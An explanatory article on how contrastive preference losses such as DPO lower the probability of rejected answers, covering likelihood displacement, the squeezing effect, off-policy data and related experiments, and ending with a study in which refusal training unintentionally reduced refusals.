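# Training language models with rejected answers: how contrastive preference losses suppress outputs, and the side effects

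## How a preference loss uses the rejected answer

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and can produce both good and bad answers to the same prompt. Developers collect pairs of answers, have a person or another model mark the better one, and train on these comparisons to make answers of the better kind more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a simple way to do this, known as DPO, which spread quickly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

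DPO is the best-known contrastive preference loss. A loss is a number that training makes smaller, and a contrastive preference loss shrinks as the model favors the preferred response more strongly over the rejected one. Training can achieve this by making the preferred response more likely or the rejected one less likely, and each DPO update pushes toward both. The push against the rejected response, called the negative gradient, works much like machine unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. This push is easy to overlook because a preference dataset looks like a collection of good answers with bad ones included for comparison.

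### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To get the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

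$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, $y_k$ for the token at position $k$ in the response, $y_{<k}$ for the response tokens before it, and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response.

These products shrink quickly. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log probability of this response is 200 times $\log 0.5$, or about −139. All logarithms here are natural. A fall of 1 in log probability makes a response about 2.7 times less likely, and a fall of 10 makes it about 22,000 times less likely.

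In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer supplies example responses and minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for each, which raises their probability. Other responses lose some probability because the total is fixed, but the data doesn't label any of them as bad.

### Preference pairs and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The data are on-policy if the responses are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if other models or people wrote them. The difference matters when the loss lowers the probability of the rejected response, because the model was fairly likely to write an on-policy response but may almost never have produced an off-policy one. Many datasets mix the two. For example, Lambert describes how the developers of Tülu 3 added responses from their own model to a larger pool from other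 models.

DPO also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. This is usually the SFT model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for a dataset, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses and started DPO from it.

### The DPO loss

The loss comes from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to score responses. They then train the language model to earn a high score $r(x,y)$, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This trade-off has a known best solution:

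$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which comes out as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt.

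They put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, a common formula in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference of the two rewards. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all, only probabilities from two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

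Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ is its parameters, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The developer picks the positive constant $\beta$; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. For any response $y$, $\Delta(y)$ is its gain in log probability relative to the reference model, and the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the preferred response's gain and the rejected response's gain. Before the first update the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

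### One weight, two pushes

To see what a training step does, take the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. For a single pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The gradient of $m$ itself is simple, because the reference model is frozen and its terms are constants that drop out. Write $g^+$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, the direction in which the preferred response gains log probability fastest, and $g^-$ for the corresponding direction of the rejected response. Then

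$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

Multiply the two and the result is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}_{\text{shared weight}}\Big[\underbrace{g^+}_{\text{raises the preferred response}} \underbrace{-\,g^-}_{\text{lowers the rejected response}}\Big].$$

Gradient descent pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight on each.

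The weight shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ it starts at 0.05, falls to about 0.0018 at a margin of 4, and rises towards 0.1 for pairs on which the model has moved the wrong way. Training therefore mostly acts on pairs the model has not yet separated. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ and lowering $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$ without this weight, and on summarisation their model degenerated into repeating the word "when". They attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$.

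But the weight depends only on the margin. If the preferred response's log-probability starts to fall, the upward push on it does not get stronger as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls faster.

### A better loss with both responses less likely

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that, over a training run, the preferred response falls by 10 in log probability and the rejected one falls by 50. The margin is $0.1 \times (-10 + 50) = 4$, and the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(4)$, or 0.018. It has dropped from 0.693 to nearly nothing. Meanwhile the answer that the annotator liked has become some 22,000 times less likely. Other histories lead to the same place:

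| Change in log probability, preferred | Change in log probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | 0 | 4 | 0.018 |
| +20 | −20 | 4 | 0.018 |
| −10 | −50 | 4 | 0.018 |

A developer who watches only the loss cannot tell these three runs apart.

The bottom row is common in practice. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both log probabilities falling in Pythia-410M, a small open model, during DPO on a standard set of dialogues, while the gap between them widens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, which they define as a drop in the average log probability of the preferred responses even though training has reduced the preference loss. They do not treat it as harmful in itself, because it does no harm if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as paraphrases of it might be.

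The preferred response can fall even though every update contains a push to raise it, and part of the reason may be the starting point. *From r to* $Q^*$ (2024) points out that the average of the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, which can never be positive. So once the model has changed at all, responses typical of the reference model must on average have lost log probability. If developers built the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, those responses are typical of it. In the paper's experiment, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and summaries of Reddit posts, the preferred responses fell when SFT came first and stayed above their starting level when it did not. The identity holds for good changes as well as bad ones, which is another reason not to read a fall as damage. It also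 cannot be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues found the preferred response falling in models without that round of SFT too.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the logarithm in the loss as another reason. The curve of $\log p$ gets steeper as $p$ approaches zero, so taking a little probability from an already unlikely rejected response lowers the loss more than adding the same amount to a likelier preferred one. If the rejected response's probability falls to zero, the loss reaches its minimum whatever the preferred response's probability is, as long as it is above zero.

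### Answers that nobody labelled

Probabilities sum to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, responses outside the pair must gain it. Suppose a prompt has short answers, and the preferred one starts at 0.3, the rejected one at 0.2 and all others together at 0.5. Training then lowers the preferred answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.01. The loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.57, and the other answers' combined probability rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

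When a loss lowers the probability of a long response, probability shifts to other outputs token by token. Any particular 200-token answer had almost no probability as a whole to begin with. But a fall of 50 in its log probability is 0.25 per token, which cuts each token's probability by about 22% on average. At each of those positions, the lost probability goes to other tokens in the vocabulary, and the text can continue from there into a different answer.

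Nothing in the loss steers this transfer towards good answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the objective contains no explicit signal to raise the probability of good responses that are absent from the dataset. Even for preferred responses in the dataset, Kyunghyun Cho points out in his blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that minimising the loss gives no reason to expect them to become likelier than an arbitrary other sequence. Which outputs gain depends largely on what the model already tends to produce. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a shift in probability towards outputs that were likely at the start, a tendency related to what researchers call the squeezing effect.

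Although the reference model enters the derivation as an anchor, a model can minimize the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to an answer the reference model would never write. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0, and the data consist of one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. If the new model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. A model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1 and the third answer 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss.

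This happens because DPO compares the model with the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead applies the penalty to new text that the model generates during training, so a strange answer that gains probability is penalized once it is sampled. In the example, the penalty would be infinite because the reference probability is exactly 0. That zero is artificial, but Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of a response that the preference data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23.

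A larger $\beta$ does not fix this. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed the case in which no response occurs in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability freely. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the rejected responses have probability zero and the preferred ones have any probability above zero, however small. The value of $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches this minimum but not where the minimum is. If many annotators judged each pair and some of them disagreed, it would help, because the loss would be lowest at a finite margin. With a 75 to 25 split, that margin is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and increasing it further raises the loss. Fisch and colleagues note that real datasets tend to have one judgement per pair, or at most a few. Even with many judgements, only the margin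 would stabilise, and the probabilities of both responses could still fall together.

It is debatable how much weight to give these theoretical results, because they describe the end point of training and actual runs stop well short of it. DPO also works for many purposes. In the original experiments, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The theory does establish that the loss has no built-in guard against the drift, which is why later variants such as DPOP add one.

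### Lowering probabilities before DPO

Researchers were training models on what not to write some years before DPO. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their method, unlikelihood training, kept the SFT loss and added a term $-\log(1 - \pi(c \mid x_{<t}))$ for each unwanted token $c$. The unwanted tokens were mostly ones that had already appeared in the text so far, $x_{<t}$. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues extended the method to collected examples of things a dialogue model should not say, to make its answers more consistent.

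Gradient ascent unlearning is cruder and needs no preferred text. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) reversed the sign of the ordinary training loss on passages that a model had memorised, some of which might contain private information. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes a later method of this type, by Yao and colleagues, that also uses only negative samples.

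In unlikelihood training, the downward push on a token's softmax score is proportional to the token's current probability, so it fades as the token becomes rare. In gradient ascent, the push is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is strongest when the token is already rare, and someone has to decide when to stop training. (The crude baseline that produced "when when when" was called unlikelihood, but it lowered the log probability directly and so had the same problem as gradient ascent.) DPO added an upward push on the preferred response and made both pushes fade as the margin between the two responses grows. Negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, later dropped the preferred response but kept the fading.

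Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than text it had never seen. They also ran nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks to check whether the model kept its other abilities. The damage was slight for larger models but substantial when many passages were removed at once. Preference training calls for the same two checks on a larger scale, because every pair in the dataset contains an answer to suppress. One check is whether suppressing rejected answers reduces the model's general capability. The other is whether, when the rejected answers share a subject, the model loses its knowledge of that subject or only stops bringing it up.

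## Where the probability goes during DPO training

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) studied where the probability goes when both responses in a preference pair become less likely. They derived how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions on any other example, then tested this derivation by tracking several thousand test responses during training.

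### One update in three factors

Suppose a training step uses an input $x_u$ with target $y_u$, and the question is what happens to the model's prediction on some other input $x_o$. If the response is a single token, then for a small step

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \;\approx\; -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

The left side is a list with one entry per vocabulary token, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The right side is easiest to read from right to left.

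$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the scores before softmax. In SFT it equals $\pi(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_{y_u}$, where $e_{y_u}$ is a vector with a one at the target token and zeros elsewhere. Because of the minus sign in front, the step raises the target's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

$\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the similarity between the two examples. The same parameters produce both predictions, so a change made for $x_u$ also moves the logits for $x_o$, and $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with handwritten digits. After a training step on an image of a 4, the network gives more probability to "4" when given an image of a 9, because the shapes are similar, while its predictions on dissimilar digits hardly change.

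The matrix $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$ depends only on the current prediction. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. Raising all logits by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, so a token becomes more likely only if its logit's change is greater than this average.

For a longer response the contributions of all token positions add up. Each position has its own context $\chi$, made of the prompt and the response so far. DPO supplies two directions with opposite signs:

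$$-\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\big[\mathcal{K}(\chi_o,\chi^+)\,\mathcal{G}^+ - \mathcal{K}(\chi_o,\chi^-)\,\mathcal{G}^-\big], \qquad \mathcal{G}^{\pm} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi^{\pm}) - e_{y^{\pm}}\big)$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the shared weight in the DPO gradient. The account depends on an example's relative influence on other examples staying fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly on the digits. For language models they could only compute a lower bound, because the full matrix takes too much compute.

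### The squeezing effect on four tokens

To see what a downward push does on its own, leave $\mathcal{K}$ aside and apply the push straight to the logits at one position. One unit step of gradient descent on the log probability of token $y$ changes the logits $z$ as follows:

$$z_y \to z_y - (1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + p_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

The penalised token's logit falls. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely of them rises the most.

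If four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one, their logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Multiplying each old probability by $e$ to the power of its logit change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.098 and 0.004. Dividing these by their total, 1.756, gives the new probabilities.

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
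|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalising token D lowers its probability by less than 0.01, because that probability was already small. But token A gains 0.10, and over 90% of that comes from B and C, which the step didn't penalise. A second identical step raises A to 0.89 and leaves B at 0.08 and C at 0.03. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

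The same step against A behaves the way most people would expect. A falls and the three others all rise.

The formula with the three factors explains the difference. For a small step, an unpenalised token $i$ gains probability only if

$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum on the right measures how peaked the distribution is, and here it is 0.54. If D is the penalised token, the left side for B is only 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21, so B does not gain probability. If A is penalised, even D gains, because its left side is 0.01 + 0.70 = 0.71. Fewer tokens gain when the penalised token is less likely and the distribution is more peaked.

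Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a softmax classifier, penalising a token always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other token, whatever the distribution. The effect on the remaining tokens is not guaranteed, but it tends to depend on how peaked the distribution is. In a flat distribution they share the gains equally, and in a very peaked one they all lose probability.

### Why off-policy rejected answers are riskier

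Most tokens in an on-policy rejected answer already had a fair probability, so pushing them down is like pushing down A. An off-policy rejected answer may contain many tokens that the model would almost never choose, and pushing those down is like pushing down D.

Ren and Sutherland ran a small simulation with 50 classes, a handful of which started out likely. When they pushed down the most likely class, its probability went to the other likely classes and the rest barely changed. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class's probability rose sharply and every other class's fell, including those that had been nearly as likely as the top one. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes, and language models commonly have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

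Every pair starts DPO training with the same margin, so DPO initially pushes down a rejected answer that the model would never have written as hard as one it writes all the time.

The upward push on the preferred response can reduce the squeezing in some places. Up to and including the first token where the two responses differ, their contexts are identical, so the $\pi$ terms in $\mathcal{G}^+$ and $\mathcal{G}^-$ cancel. At that token, the step raises one logit, lowers another and leaves the remaining tokens in their old proportions. After it, the contexts differ and the terms cancel only partially at best. Ren and Sutherland analyse the downward push alone and leave its interaction with the upward one to later work, so their proof does not show how much squeezing a complete DPO step causes. Razin and colleagues, who studied that interaction, put more weight on how similar the two responses'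 internal representations are.

These effects don't make negative gradients inherently harmful. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes squeezing to gradient ascent "improperly applied", and *Gradient-Gated DPO* likewise says the problem arises once a rejected response has become extremely improbable. Lowering its probability further then teaches the model little about the preference. *SPS* (2026) also describes squeezing in reinforcement learning.

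### Following 500 prompts through training

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real models by training Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 training pairs at random from either Anthropic-HH, which contains dialogues with human preference labels, or UltraFeedback, which has AI ratings.

For 500 of the prompts, they prepared 14 kinds of response and tracked the average log probability of each. These included the preferred and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both (some keeping the meaning, others only the format), preferred answers to other questions, an unrelated sentence about a dancing purple cat, and incoherent strings of words.

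In Ren and Sutherland's SFT baseline, the preferred responses became more likely throughout training. Rephrasings of them became slightly more likely at first, because they resemble the preferred responses, but later became less likely. The probability of shuffled words fell from the start. Preferred answers to *other* training questions also kept becoming more likely, which Ren and Sutherland offer as an explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with material from another.

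During DPO training, the probability of nearly every type of response fell, though the relative rates of decline matched the theory. The preferred response lost probability more slowly than its rephrasings, while the rejected response lost it faster than its rephrasings. Rephrasings of preferred responses also declined more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones, although the model had trained on neither. But similarity to the rejected response could hardly explain why unrelated English sentences and shuffled words also became less probable, and much faster than they had under SFT.

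The missing probability moved to the model's most likely tokens. At each position along the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland took the token that currently had the highest probability under the model and summed the log probabilities of these tokens. Over eight epochs of DPO (an epoch is one pass through the data), the sum rose from −113 to −63. It rose faster than the log probability of the preferred responses had during SFT, which went from −130 to −90.

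This measure uses the model's most likely token at each step, given the *preferred* answer up to that point, so these tokens need not form a text that the model would write by itself. It does show that the model came to put much more probability on its top token at each step. The effect is weaker in practice because developers typically run about one epoch of DPO, not eight, and usually use a lower learning rate than for SFT.

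Another comparison supports the squeezing account. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for zero, one or ten epochs before DPO, with the same learning rate in both stages. The longer the SFT stage, the faster the probability of the tracked responses fell once DPO began. Longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and leaves the rejected answers less likely, and both should strengthen the squeeze. This may also partly explain the similar effect of SFT in *From r to* $Q^*$.

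The tokens that gain probability are those to which the model already gave high probability, whether or not they make a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains the repetitive text some models produce after long preference training. As the distribution sharpens, sampling becomes more like always choosing the most likely token, and Welleck and colleagues' baseline model kept repeating itself when its text was generated that way. The link is plausible, but Ren and Sutherland did not test it in isolation. They also expect the problem to be worse when developers train a model on its own outputs over several rounds, because each round would reinforce the tendencies of the last.

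### Training on the rejected answer first

If the danger comes from pushing down answers that are already improbable, one remedy is to make them more probable before DPO. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran DPO. The procedure is counterintuitive because it first teaches the model answers that DPO then has to suppress. It is also a fairly direct test of the theory, since the preference pairs stay the same and only their probabilities under the model change.

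The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B and the Anthropic-HH dataset. After two epochs of SFT, both versions of the model went through identical DPO training and then answered up to 1,000 test questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged the answers. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the version that had seen both the chosen and rejected responses during SFT.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
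|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the new recipe does slightly worse than the standard one, as expected of a model trained on bad answers. After DPO it wins at every stage, but the margin varies widely by judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, its 52% win rate after two epochs with Claude as the judge is within the noise. As predicted, the probability of untrained responses fell more slowly during DPO, and the model's most likely outputs ended up less dominant than in the standard version.

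Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate outputs from the comparison. The standard recipe produced more of them, so the win rates may understate the new recipe's benefit. On the other hand, the new recipe starts DPO from a weaker model, which they acknowledge may have more room to improve. The win rates also come from one small model and one dataset. With the new recipe, on the schedule both recipes shared, four epochs of DPO beat six by 63% to 37% according to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 53% to 47% according to Claude, so longer DPO training can still do harm.

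### Dispersion, similarity and the source of the data

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, came to the same problem from the loss function. Their title refers to three tendencies of DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of training into mere suppression, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. They start from the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability. Writing $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, they get

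$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the preferred response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the DPO loss is 20 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to an equal change in the preferred one's. As the rejected response's probability $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the slope of the loss with respect to $\pi^-$ grows without limit, while the slope with respect to the preferred response's probability approaches zero.

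This imbalance is compatible with the equal weights in the DPO gradient, because those weights apply to log probabilities rather than probabilities. It arises because the logarithm is steep near zero, which *Rethinking DPO* also identified as a cause. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the two gradients are the same size at the level of single-token logits. Their derivation does show that the shared weight, DPO's built-in brake, is weak. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin that is already large, the rejected response has to become another ten billion times less likely before the weight drops to a tenth of its current value.

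The same sequence occurs in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which are absent from the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it along with the rejected ones, and the lost probability went to the two unseen responses. When preferred and rejected responses both started out likely, as on-policy responses would, the best answer reached a probability of about 0.6 and little probability went to the unseen responses.

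Yan and colleagues describe the lost probability as dispersing at random over unseen responses, whereas Ren and Sutherland describe it as concentrating on the likeliest token. The toy model has only two unseen responses, so it is little help in choosing between these descriptions. They may also be compatible, because if probability shifts to the model's likeliest token at each position, the resulting text can easily be one that no annotator saw. In real language models, the measured rise in the probability of the likeliest tokens supports concentration.

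The larger experiment in *3D-Properties* varied the source of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The answers came either from the 33-billion-parameter model or from an outside source, which was the dataset's own solutions for preferred answers and Qwen, a weaker model, for rejected ones. GPT-4 graded the results, and the table gives the share of answers with full marks, averaged over two test sets.

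| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no DPO) | (no DPO) | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The results for the 13-billion-parameter model fit the theory. Training it on rejected answers from Qwen made it perform worse than skipping DPO entirely, whichever preferred answers they were paired with. The results for the 33-billion-parameter model don't fit. It did nearly as well when the preferred and rejected answers both came from outside as when both were its own, and worse when one came from each source. The 13-billion result is also harder to interpret because that model's "on-policy" answers came from a larger model in the same family. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models'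 outputs have similar distributions, but some of the gain could come from the answers being better.

They also tested a weaker push against the rejected response by giving it its own, smaller $\beta$. On poem generation, scores improved as they lowered this value from the standard setting to about 0.08 and declined below that, so the model was evidently learning something from its rejected answers. They suspect that if the push is too weak, DPO becomes similar to SFT and generalises less well.

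Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a DPO step raises a response's probability if its win rate against the responses it is paired with in the data is higher than the win rate implied by the model's current log ratios, and lowers it if the win rate is lower. At the start of training, the implied win rate is 50% for every response.

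By this rule, the probability of a preferred response that appears in only one pair should never fall, because the response has won all its comparisons and the implied win rate always stays below 100%. Yet when Kim and colleagues took one training step on a whole dataset, the probabilities of many preferred responses fell. When they took a step on a single pair, the result matched the theorem, except that the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also rose. They conclude that correlations between responses are part of the cause. Each pair's update also changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs, and the combined effect of many such changes can outweigh the increase from a preferred response's own pair.

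In Ren and Sutherland's terms, this effect comes from $\mathcal{K}$. The theorem also leaves out $\mathcal{A}$, since under it a response outside the data can keep its probability while others change. It therefore could not have produced squeezing. The experiment shows that spillover matters, but it does not rule out that squeezing matters too.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with better ones, sampling several from the model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO on the improved data beat DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons, and a second round of improvement raised the figure to 58.6%. The new answers were better and closer to what the model would write, so the gain could come from higher quality, on-policy sampling, or both.

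### Does a less likely preferred answer mean a worse model?

All these researchers try to explain why the preferred response's probability falls, and most try to prevent it. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024), a study done at the AI company Cohere, tested whether preventing the fall would improve a model.

They trained two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a proprietary dataset. They used DPO and two related losses: IPO, which targets a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one, and a hinge loss, which stops increasing the margin once it is wide enough. They tried six values of each loss's main constant. Throughout training, they recorded the likelihood of the preferred and rejected responses and used a reward model to compare the trained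 model's answers to 433 prompts with those of models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The best checkpoints tended to give preferred responses a likelihood in the middle of the range, so higher likelihood did not reliably mean better answers. A curve with a peak fitted the data about a quarter more closely than a straight line. Wider gaps between preferred and rejected responses did not reliably improve answers either, and with DPO and IPO, very wide gaps went with worse answers after about 1,000 steps. Adding an SFT term to the loss, a popular way to keep the preferred response likely, affected the results only by changing that likelihood, and answers again got worse when it was too high.

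Shi and colleagues attribute the peak to diversity. When the preferred responses lose a little probability, the model varies its wording more and performs better on new prompts. However, on two sets of trivia questions, the models that kept the preferred responses more likely recalled more facts.

They also looked for signs that the decline had gone too far. One was the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose at first and then began to fall, often at about the point where answer quality began to drop. Falling entropy means that probability is concentrating on a few of these tokens, as it would under squeezing. The early rise suggests that squeezing wasn't dominant from the beginning, at least in these single-epoch runs.

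The hinge loss failed in a different way. Entropy kept rising while probability shifted from the ten most likely tokens to the rest of the vocabulary, and the outputs became more random. This flattening can make a model switch languages unintentionally. A developer who tracks only the preferred response's log probability would see the same decline in both failures and in a healthy run.

A moderate fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore compatible with a better model and may even help. But the evidence is only correlations across checkpoints, and a reward model did the judging. An average over 433 varied prompts could also hide a narrower failure, in which probability moves from a preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning.

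## Refusal training that made two models refuse less

When a long preferred response loses probability, it is hard to tell which responses gain it, because many different texts can each gain a little. Razin and colleagues therefore started with one-word answers, then moved on to a realistic task, training two chat models to refuse dangerous requests.

### One prompt and two words

The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a person with a certain trait would or would not make. The trait here was a belief that the end justifies the means, and the model had to answer in one word whether it would make each statement. One example from Razin and colleagues is "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals".

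They first ran one epoch of SFT on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The target answer was No, Never, Maybe or Perhaps for statements that fit the trait, and Yes, Sure or a similar word for the rest. Each DPO run then trained for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one preferred and one rejected word. They did ten runs for each pair of words, each on a different prompt, and reported those in which the loss fell at every step.

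| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Similar words that gained | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of no | Yes, in several spellings |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of no | yes, Yeah |
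| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of yes | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of sure | Maybe, No, Never |

A vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes", and each of these with a space in front. In Llama-3-8B, the preferred token "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but to tokens that mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning. Their main example is OLMo-1B, where training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

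In all three catastrophic cases in the table, the preferred and rejected words were close in meaning. When the words were opposites, only other spellings of the preferred word gained probability. Whether displacement is catastrophic also depends on the task. In mathematics, almost any displacement is, because few answers are correct.

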